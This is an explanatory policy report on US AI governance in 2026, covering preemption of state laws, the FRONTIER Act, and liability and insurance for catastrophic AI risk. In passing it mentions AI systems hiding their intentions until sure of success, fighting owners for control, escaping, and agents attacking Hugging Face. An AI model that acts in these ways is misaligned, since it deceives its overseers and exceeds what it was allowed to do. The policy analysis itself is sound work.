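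The charter that the task force adopted on October 15 gave it until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of risks from cyberattacks, biology and loss of "model control". Michael will build a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents. The task force's leaders warned companies not to delay such reports, but did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting.

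### Who has influence in December 2026?

Trump makes the final decision, and people who can reach him directly have more influence than their formal positions suggest. Sacks still advises him though he no longer holds the czar's job, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang advises him too, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). The best evidence of the tech right's strength comes from May, when its members delayed an order that Trump's own staff had prepared. The signed version gave the government a third of the time in the earlier draft, though the tech right couldn't stop the order altogether.

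Investors and executives no longer dominate the formal posts. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology, and the National Security Agency decides which models count as dangerous. The tech right is still well represented on the task force, since Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz and Michael was an executive at Uber. Clayton also shares the tech right's main goal, and told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

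Influence over the testing center has also shifted toward the White House. Three of the center's senior officials will move to the White House and answer to Trump's science adviser and his national cyber director, according to a report by The Information cited by CNA. This could lead the White House to listen more to safety testers, or make it easier for political staff to overrule them.

Republicans in Congress are less dependable allies. According to Freedom Bunker, Senate majority leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, were already negotiating with Democrats before the midterms over a power to block unsafe models. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Sacks says they are "100%" certain to push for AI legislation, but Trump could veto it.

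### The case for acceleration

The first argument for acceleration is economic growth. An economy that grows by 3% a year for 20 years ends up about 22% larger than one that grows by 2%. Economists disagree about whether AI could add that much. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years, while the economist Daron Acemoglu put the gain in American productivity at no more than 0.7% over a similar period. The larger forecasts usually depend on more powerful AI, which is also what worries safety advocates most.

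Medical examples make the harm of delaying AI easier to see. Trump has ordered agencies to use AI in research on childhood cancer, and his order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) presents AI as an important frontier of science. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen called preventable deaths caused by slowing AI a form of murder.

Suppose that AI would eventually prevent 5% of the roughly ten million cancer deaths in the world each year. Delaying it by a year would then cost $L=500{,}000$ lives. If the delay also lowered the probability of an AI catastrophe that killed all $N=8$ billion people, it would save more lives than it cost whenever the reduction was larger than

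$$\Delta p=\frac{L}{N}=\frac{500{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{16{,}000}$$

Delaying AI could be justified even if it would bring large medical benefits, but only if the delay makes AI safer. Accelerationists doubt that it would, because foreign rivals would keep developing AI and researchers learn about safety by working with powerful models. Critics answer that developers could use the extra time for testing, and that most proposed rules would slow them by weeks or months.

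The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied this tradeoff in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). Under one standard assumption about how people value extra income, a one-in-three chance of extinction could be worth taking for very fast growth. If extra income loses its value more quickly as people get richer, only a small risk is acceptable. Longer lives can justify a larger risk than higher incomes can, so medicine is a better argument for acceleration than economic growth is. But Jones's model is based on the average person's interests, and voters might reasonably object to a few companies taking that risk for them.

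The security argument is that the United States can defend itself better if it has the strongest models first. Trump's June order, for example, set up a clearinghouse to use AI to find and fix software flaws. But the same models can be used for attacks, and being first doesn't help if the developer cannot control its own agents.

Accelerationists also have evidence that rules can do damage. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in a 2022 study that Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store, and that launches of new apps fell by half. Rules written early may also fit the technology badly a few years later. But the GDPR applied to small app makers as well as large companies, while most proposals on catastrophic risk cover only the few companies that can afford to train frontier models. Critics of acceleration add that a catastrophe, unlike a bad rule,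 can't be reversed.

### Does the tech right speak for Republican voters?

The turn to acceleration mostly doesn't reflect Republican voters' views on regulation. Most Republicans in the autumn 2026 polls still wanted stricter rules, even though a Republican president had promoted acceleration for nearly two years. Trump's voters are closer to the tech right on competition with China, and Republicans have become less worried about AI in daily life since 2023, so Trump and his allies may have persuaded some of them.

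Trump probably had more freedom to follow his donors on AI than on visas for skilled foreign workers, because many Republicans vote based on immigration and very few vote based on AI. In December 2024, Musk and other technology executives argued with Trump's populist supporters over one such visa, the H-1B. Trump initially sided with Musk, but in September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B applications.

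## Why did populist and religious conservatives fight federal limits on state AI laws?

Populist and religious conservatives distrust large technology companies and doubt that Congress will restrain them. States, including many run by Republicans, had already begun writing AI rules, so federal limits on those rules looked to these conservatives like a favor to the companies. They helped defeat such limits in Congress twice in 2025. Trump has since tried to weaken state laws through executive action, while a Republican and a Democrat in the House have offered the states better and better terms.

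### The populist case

Populist anger at technology companies began well before ChatGPT. Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop in October 2020, and Twitter and Facebook suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021. Many conservatives concluded that these companies would use whatever power they had against conservatives. They also resented Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, when the internet industry was young, to protect websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The law now protects some of the richest companies in the world. To populists, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws looked like the same mistake. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee said it could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to R Street Institute's *AI moratorium removed from 'Big, Beautiful Bill' in 99-1 Senate vote*.

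Josh Hawley has turned several of these complaints into bills. In 2023 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed denying AI companies the protection of Section 230. In September 2025 parents told his Senate subcommittee that chatbots had encouraged their children to kill themselves, and the next month he and Blumenthal proposed banning AI companions for minors. He has also proposed requiring companies to report layoffs caused by AI and the government to evaluate advanced models for catastrophic risks. In a September 2025 speech to the National Conservatism Conference, he accused AI developers of pursuing transhumanism, the project of using technology to surpass human nature, at the expense of ordinary workers.

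Steve Bannon also suspects that developers want to replace people as well as their jobs. His show, War Room, has had a transhumanism editor. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. He has complained that Washington regulates nail salons more strictly than AI.

Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, called the moratorium a violation of states' rights. She had voted for the bill containing it in May 2025, but admitted in June that she hadn't known it was there and said she would have voted no if she had. She also objected that nobody knew what AI would be able to do within ten years. This second objection would worry even people who don't care about states' rights, because restricting legislators is more dangerous when they can't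 predict what they will need to regulate.

Populist conservatives objected mostly to removing state protections before Congress had put anything in their place. Hawley wants national AI laws, and Blackburn said she would accept preemption once Congress had passed laws on children's safety and online privacy, so federalism alone doesn't explain their position.

### What religious conservatives asked for

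Southern Baptists made some of the earliest church statements on AI, but these concerned principles more than legislation. In 2019 their Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which opposed using AI to violate human rights and handing moral responsibility to machines, including in war. In a 2023 resolution, the Southern Baptist Convention asked civic, industry and church leaders to develop and regulate AI with great care. Neither statement took a position on whether Washington or the states should regulate AI.

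Two evangelical leaders with ties to Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, addressed catastrophic risk directly in an open letter to him in May 2025. They supported the rapid development of AI tools that could cure diseases, but opposed autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. They asked Trump to consider an advisory body on what AI should do as well as what it can do.

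The Institute for Family Studies had a more practical reason to defend state laws. In 2022, its scholars and scholars at the Ethics and Public Policy Center, another conservative research group, wrote *Protecting Teens from Big Tech*, which suggested state laws such as age verification and parental consent for social media. Utah passed a parental-consent law the next year. On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check users' ages. The Senate voted on the moratorium four days later, so pro-family groups risked losing power in the states just as their strategy there was succeeding.

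Preemption's supporters have repeatedly offered to exempt child-safety laws, which could satisfy some of these groups. But that exemption would not reassure populists who are worried about jobs or about machines that nobody can control.

### How the moratorium failed

House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending bill, which the House passed by one vote on May 22, 2025. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". States could still have enforced general laws that treated AI like other technology, such as a ban on fraud, but not a rule written for software that screens job applicants.

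Senate Republicans planned to pass the bill through budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority. Under the Byrd Rule, senators can remove provisions from such a bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental, and a plain ban on state AI laws seemed vulnerable. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to BEAD, a $42 billion program for expanding broadband, so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive the money. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that this complied with the Byrd Rule, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

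Cruz later limited the condition to states that wanted part of a new $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure, as The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) describes. A state could then, in principle, keep its laws by refusing the new money. Democrats warned that the wording might still endanger broadband grants that states had already won. Losing those grants would have hurt rural Republican states as much as any others.

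Inside Privacy reports that 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. The governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, liked most of Trump's bill but asked Senate leaders to remove the moratorium.

Blackburn then tried to rescue a smaller version. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to a five-year pause that would exempt laws on child sexual abuse material, deceptive practices and the use of people's likenesses without consent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. The last exemption mattered to musicians in her state, which had outlawed unauthorized AI imitations of their voices in 2024. But even exempt laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, a phrase that companies could have used to challenge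 almost any of them in court.

Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. On the Senate floor she said, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology." She, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Susan Collins sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate voted on it at about 4:30 a.m. on July 1, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator to vote against it.

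### Why 99 to 1 overstates the opposition

The Senate was far more divided on preemption than the vote suggests. Whitford (2025) reports in *US Senate drops plan to block state AI laws* that Cruz had given up on his plan before the vote began, and he voted to remove it himself. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes his admission that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". By then, Republicans who favored the moratorium had nothing to gain from defending it against their own governors.

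IAPP reports that only four Republican senators vocally opposed the moratorium from the start. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus had joined them, opponents would have had 51 votes, just enough to remove it. Without Blackburn, they would have had 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. This rough count leaves out Republicans with private doubts, but it helps explain why Cruz made so many concessions to Blackburn.

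Some senators also opposed this moratorium but not preemption in general. A later AI bill from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office has its own preemption section.

Cruz tried to portray the defeat as partisan. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* lists the opponents he blamed, including China, California governor Gavin Newsom and left-wing groups that he said wanted blue states to mandate "woke AI". He left out the Republican governors and attorneys general. But his point about blue states raised a real difficulty for populists, since a law that lets Arkansas write its own AI rules also lets California do so.

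### The defense bill and Trump's order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump publicly supported the idea. Hawley, Greene, Bannon and the governors of Arkansas and Florida objected, as did many Democrats. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven from the Democratic caucus. On December 2 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for preemption. Legisletter's *AI regulation* lists another proposal, a House bill by Michael Baumgartner of Washington for a single national AI standard, with no action since December 2025.

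Nine days after Scalise's concession, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal state laws, so he used lawsuits and money to pressure the states. He told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is challenging state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after a state has paid for its internet connections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This revived the link to broadband money without a vote in Congress.

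One of the order's legal theories is that some state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce in other states. The Supreme Court made such cases harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold there, even though most of the affected farms were elsewhere. The theory could still work against a law that discriminates against companies from other states.

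Trump also told his advisers to draft legislation that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. These exceptions addressed some of the objections conservatives had raised in the summer.

Trump's staff also opposed at least one Republican's bill. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Many things can decide a local primary, but the White House's opposition to his bill evidently didn't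 keep him from winning.

### Preemption without Congress

On March 20, 2026, the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework. EPIC called it "light on protection" the same day. The framework had no legal force, because Congress would still have to write and pass a law.

On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about preemption under existing law. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems, is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Federal law can override a state law without mentioning it if nobody could obey both, or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals. But Congress has passed no general AI law, so the FTC would have to rely on its older power to police unfair and deceptive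 business practices. EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only explains how an agency reads the law, so courts would make the final decision.

States facing lawsuits over their AI laws may weaken them before a court rules. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, and Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on May 14, before any judge had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast. But Colorado's businesses and politicians had been arguing about the law since 2024, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

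### Three versions of the FRONTIER Act

In return for preemption, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have offered states a bill that would place federal duties on frontier developers. The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that they released on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They reworked that part and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Trahan published a summary of a further rewrite on November 19, but Obernolte has not endorsed it.

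| Version | State laws it would override | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Laws that specifically regulate AI model development | Three years |
| July bill | New duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports | Permanent |
| Trahan's November rewrite | Laws less protective than the federal one | No limit announced |

The June draft drew a protest letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states, including Fiefia. The draft would have overridden some laws that have little to do with catastrophe. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, gives the example of a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The July bill appears to spare that law, because the bill covers disclosures only when they relate to catastrophic risk. It also preserves general laws, rules for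 businesses that use AI, protections for minors and states' control over their own AI purchases.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large frontier developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists RAISE among the laws the July clause was meant to displace, so New York could not enforce its deadline even if the federal one were much longer. Under Trahan's floor, the 72-hour deadline would stand if Congress gave developers 15 days, but a 24-hour federal deadline would replace it.

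If $s$ is the strictness of New York's rule and $f$ that of the federal rule, a developer would face

$$\text{July bill: } f\qquad\qquad\text{floor: }\max(s,f)$$

The July version is especially favorable to developers that have no federal duties ($f = 0$). *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, applies its duties only to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but its preemption clause protects anybody who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model. So a state couldn't require a company with a dangerous biological model below that threshold to report a catastrophic-risk incident, even though federal law wouldn't require it either.

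A floor requires a way to decide whether one law is more protective than another. New York's RAISE caps fines at $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, while the July bill allows up to $1 million for every day a violation continues. A state could therefore have the shorter deadline but the weaker penalty. Courts could compare the laws provision by provision and keep the stricter version of each, or compare them as a whole and choose one. Trahan hasn't released the full text of her rewrite, so it isn't clear which approach she prefers.

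### The case for one national standard

Catastrophic risks cross state borders. If a model trained in Texas helped someone release a pathogen in Ohio, Ohio's AI law might have done nothing to prevent it, and a strict California law would have helped only if the developer did business there. A state that requires expensive safety work bears much of the political burden, while people everywhere benefit, so states are likely to regulate too little. When a large state does act, companies may adopt its rules nationwide, and people in other states are then affected by rules written by legislators they never elected. Obernolte and Trahan add in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that a law written by both parties is more likely to survive a change of government.

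The federal government can also do things that no state can, such as use classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers. Under the July bill, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90. Each violation could cost a company $10 million a day. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside organizations to assess their safety work continuously. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce those duties too, so a lax administration couldn't block all enforcement.

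One set of rules would also let companies spend less on compliance. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, warns that states may define the same product differently or make conflicting demands. He gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the information they can collect to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A large company can pay lawyers to sort this out, but a small one might leave the state.

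Finally, Congress may not be able to pass any federal law without preemption. Many Republicans and AI companies want a national standard much more than they want new duties for developers. Accepting preemption in exchange for those duties could protect people in states that would never pass a frontier AI law of their own. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, called it "not perfect" but said the country needed something that could pass Congress, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

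### The reply

The argument about borders supports a federal law, but that law could be a floor that states may exceed. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours already meets a 15-day deadline, so companies can obey both rules when they differ only in strictness. Courts can strike down state rules that conflict with federal ones. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, said on the same panel as Schruers that Congress should match the best state protections in a national law and leave real conflicts to the courts, Keith reports. Companies would still have to file extra forms and reconcile definitions, but the July bill's sponsors named only three state laws as examples of what they wanted to displace. The 1,134 bills in the trade group's count covered far more than frontier AI.

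The larger estimates of the cost of state laws are also weak. The trade group CCIA says preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

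Timing is a stronger objection to the July bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, points out in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that state laws would lose their force immediately, while the market for outside safety assessors would take years to develop. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that if a court struck down the federal disclosure rules, perhaps on free-speech grounds, the ban on state rules could remain. Congress could fix both problems by delaying preemption until the federal duties take effect and ending it if they lapse.

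States can also revise their laws faster than Congress can. Fiefia told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was criticizing the June draft, and the permanent clause in the July bill would restrict states for even longer. He agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, so he is less opposed to a national standard than his fight with the White House suggests. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) takes a similarly mixed view of the June draft, calling it the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety but harmful overall because it overrode so many state laws.

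A national minimum that states could exceed would answer most of these objections, but it may give too little to supporters of preemption because companies would still have to follow stricter state laws. Trahan may have to proceed without Obernolte. The July bill is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and will expire when the new Congress begins in January unless both chambers pass it first. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expects a comprehensive AI law within a year.

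## Do free-market principles rule out regulating catastrophic AI risk?

Free-market principles count against some kinds of AI regulation, especially licensing by a single agency and control by a world authority. They don't require governments to leave catastrophic risk alone, because most free-market thinkers agree that people should pay for the harm they do to others. That rule is hard to apply to an AI company because it could do far more harm than it could pay for.

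### The libertarian case

**Regulators know too little.** The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, similarly argues in *Getting Out of Control* (2021) that complex systems produce order that nobody designed. AI makes the problem worse because even developers don't fully understand their models. Dean Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that many proposed legal thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier.

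In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock agree that governments should avoid regulating too much too early, but want them to build expertise in the meantime. They note that official forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power for over a decade, so a government that waits for certainty about a fast-growing technology may act too late. Ignorance is a good reason not to write detailed safety standards, but a weaker reason not to ask companies what they are building.

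**Companies capture the rules.** Regulated firms usually know more than their regulators, so officials come to rely on them even when nobody is corrupt. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats this as one reason for lawmakers not to try to keep up with new technology. Ball worries more about industries outside AI. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could press a central AI agency to protect their incomes, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review a model's advice.

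One way to reconcile regulation with free-market principles is to regulate very few companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends that frontier AI laws cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This would spare startups, but it wouldn't address the anti-monopoly worry that a few giant companies can capture their regulator.

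**Early restrictions forgo large benefits.** The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) that small differences in economic growth matter enormously over generations. In a March 2023 blog post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he added that nobody can predict where a radical technology will lead, and that society should go ahead anyway. But anyone who cares about distant generations must also care whether they will exist, and Cowen's book counts the stability of civilization among its main concerns. He therefore makes a better case that delay forgoes large benefits than that it is never justified.

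Ball makes a more commercial version of this argument. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he writes that developers have only a few months to profit from a new model before competitors catch up, and that every week of delay shortens that period. Delays that hurt developers don't necessarily hurt society, but if they discourage investment, users will lose too.

David Inserra of the Cato Institute argues in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (2024) that AI rules could let governments influence what people can say and learn. American courts have given this argument some support. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But a year later, another appeals court upheld a ban on distributing code that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the code did. The speech argument is therefore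 strong against a rule on misinformation but weak against a requirement to test whether a model can hack a power station. A ban on models explaining how to make a pathogen falls between the two.

**Global control would need dangerous power.** Adam Thierer's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) addresses proposals for an international AI authority. In its summary of the study, R Street calls such control unwise and unlikely to work, because no major power will stop developing AI while its adversaries continue. Enforcing a worldwide ban would require monitoring computing everywhere. Elsewhere, Thierer has contrasted the hypothetical existential risk from powerful AI with the "very real existential risk" of authoritarian control over computation.

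Thierer does support international communication and cooperation, and accepts that treaties can address some malicious uses. His argument also applies much less to domestic laws. New York, for example, can require a developer to report incidents without monitoring people's computers.

### Bystanders and liability

Markets work well when buyers and sellers bear the consequences of their choices. If a chatbot gives bad cooking advice, its users can switch to another. But a person who dies in an epidemic may never have used the AI model that somebody used to design the pathogen, or agreed to the risk. Even Robert Nozick, who defended a minimal state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought that people could sometimes prohibit others from imposing serious risks on them, provided they compensated those whom the prohibition disadvantaged.

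Liability appeals to many libertarians because it lets companies choose their own precautions and then charges them for the damage. Under negligence, the usual standard, a victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company must pay for the damage no matter how careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability.

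Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School prefers negligence liability, partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. But a victim suing for negligence may be unable to name a precaution that would have worked, since nobody yet knows how to make a very powerful system reliably safe.

Ball opposes holding developers liable when customers misuse their models. He argues that victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and that intelligence has even more possible misuses than a telephone. He adds that lawyers would pursue whichever company had the most money, even if a smaller one had deployed the model carelessly. He cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal vaccine compensation program.

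### A developer too poor to pay

Suppose a company plans to release a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company owns only $50 billion, so it can't lose more than that in court. If $p$ is the probability of catastrophe, $H$ the harm and $A$ the company's assets, its expected liability is

$$p\times\min(H,A)=\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\$50\text{ billion}=\$50\text{ million}$$

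or 5% of the expected harm. Now suppose that $200 million of extra safety work would remove the danger completely. It would be a bargain for society, but the company would spend $200 million to save $50 million. Executives may of course care about other people's lives, but liability is supposed to work even when they don't.

The company also has no financial reason to make a catastrophe smaller once the catastrophe is large enough to bankrupt it. Reducing the harm from $1 trillion to $100 billion would save the public $900 million in expected losses and save the company nothing.

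Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay for damage. A blog post titled *Foom Liability* suggests that the most ambitious AI labs should carry cover for roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. With $100 billion of cover added to the company's own $50 billion in assets, the company and its insurer could pay $150 billion. Their expected liability would be $150 million, or 15% of the expected harm. If the insurer could judge the risk accurately, it would charge more for a dangerous model and might refuse to cover a developer that skipped important tests.

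That is still too little to make the $200 million of safety work worthwhile. Cover for the full $1 trillion would in theory be enough, but a claim of that size would use up roughly all the capital of the American property and casualty insurance industry. Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price. Nuclear power has a similar problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires plant owners to carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, for a total of roughly $16 billion, and caps their liability beyond that. An insurance requirement can therefore end up committing the public to cover the largest losses.

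Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* instead proposes punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system did limited damage but could easily have caused a catastrophe, a court would add damages for the risk the developer had taken. The company would then pay before an actual catastrophe, which could leave it without money or the courts unable to function.

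In the example, ordinary liability leaves $950 million of expected harm uncharged. Suppose there is also a 1-in-50 chance of a near miss that causes $100 million in harm, and treat the near miss and the catastrophe as alternatives. If $q$ is the probability of the near miss, the punitive damages needed to close the gap are

$$P=\frac{p(H-A)}{q}=\frac{\$950\text{ million}}{0.02}=\$47.5\text{ billion}$$

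The company could just about pay this on top of the $100 million in compensation. Its total expected liability for the catastrophic risk would rise to $1 billion, so the safety work would now be worth buying, as long as it also prevented the near miss. But if the chance of a near miss were only 1 in 100, the damages would need to be $95 billion, nearly twice what the company owns. With these numbers, the method works fully only if near misses are at least about 19 times as likely as the catastrophe.

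Small accidents may not give warning of a catastrophe, since an AI system could hide its intentions until it was sure to succeed. Developers could also become good at preventing small, visible accidents without making the large one less likely. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only where the best precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large risk, but a court might find that hard to determine.

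The Constitution is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be acceptable, and the award here would be 475 times the compensation. In 1993 the court upheld an award of 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But the sums were far smaller, and a jury in an AI case would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened.

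Robin Hanson, an economist who is less worried than many about an AI catastrophe, avoids that estimate in *Foom Liability*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself explosively. His formula for damages is

$$D=(M+H)F^N$$

where $H$ is the actual harm, $M$ and $F$ are numbers that lawmakers choose, and $N$ counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, deception, poor monitoring by the owner, and fighting the owner for control. With $M$ at $10 million, $F$ at 2 and harm of $100 million, four signs would produce damages of $1.76 billion and all eight would produce about $28 billion.

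Hanson's formula requires a court to count, which is easier than estimating the probability of doom. Lawmakers would still have to choose $F$, and people who expect a catastrophe will want a larger number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects one, said the plan might help if it were enforced worldwide, but Thierer doubts that any government can or should attempt that.

### Private regulators

Ball instead proposes that private organizations check developers before anything goes wrong. A government commission would license several of these organizations, and developers could choose one or none. Each organization would write its own safety standards and audit its developers every year. In return, a certified developer could not face tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

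Developers would have an incentive to choose the most lenient regulator. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's license, which would end the legal protection of every company it had certified. But if the regulator covered most of the industry, officials might hesitate to revoke its license over one developer's mistakes, because that would expose all the other companies to lawsuits too.

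The plan would not shield a developer from liability if its own system escaped. OpenAI would still have been liable under tort law for its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Ball and Weil therefore agree more about loss of control than about misuse. But Ball keeps ordinary liability, which would still cover only 5% of the expected harm in the example. His plan relies almost entirely on the auditors to guard against the worst outcomes.

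A further objection, published in The Dispatch, is that companies will volunteer for private oversight only if the alternative is unpleasant, so making tort law fairer weakens their reason to join. Governments might also stop maintaining their own understanding of AI. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, likes the plan while AI remains a commercial product, but sees limits to it if governments come to treat AI as a national security matter. Trump's June 2026 order was a step in that direction.

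*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) defends voluntary industry standards more modestly, as a "second-best" approach when ideal regulation isn't available. It seems right to judge private oversight the same way, by whether it is better than the agency a government could realistically create, which might be underfunded and slow.

### Values or probabilities?

The 5% in the worked example is the company's assets divided by the harm, so it stays the same however likely a catastrophe is. The uncharged harm does depend on probability, and falls from $950 million to $950,000 if the chance of catastrophe is one in a million instead of one in a thousand. Somebody who believes the lower figure can accept Weil's whole argument and still see no point in building an insurance system around it. Weiss-Blatt's description of AI fears as a "technopanic", in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*,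 is mostly an argument about probability, and so is Thierer's claim that tyranny is the more realistic danger.

People would still disagree about other things even if they all accepted the same probability of catastrophe. One person may think faster growth justifies a small risk to everybody, while another thinks no company may take that risk without people's consent. They may also disagree about how much privacy to give up for safety. Experience could settle some of the arguments about capture and ignorance, however, because they concern how well governments and private auditors perform.

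### Did the events of 2026 change minds?

Ball's views changed the most, though he did not come to support central regulation. In February 2026 he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that trusting the labs was still the best option, but that outsiders should verify their claims. He gave the example of a watchdog group that, within a day of a model's release, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new transparency law, and noted that no trusted body existed to check the accusation. He suggested that insurers could require verification, and disclosed that he advised an AI insurance startup and owned a small stake in it.

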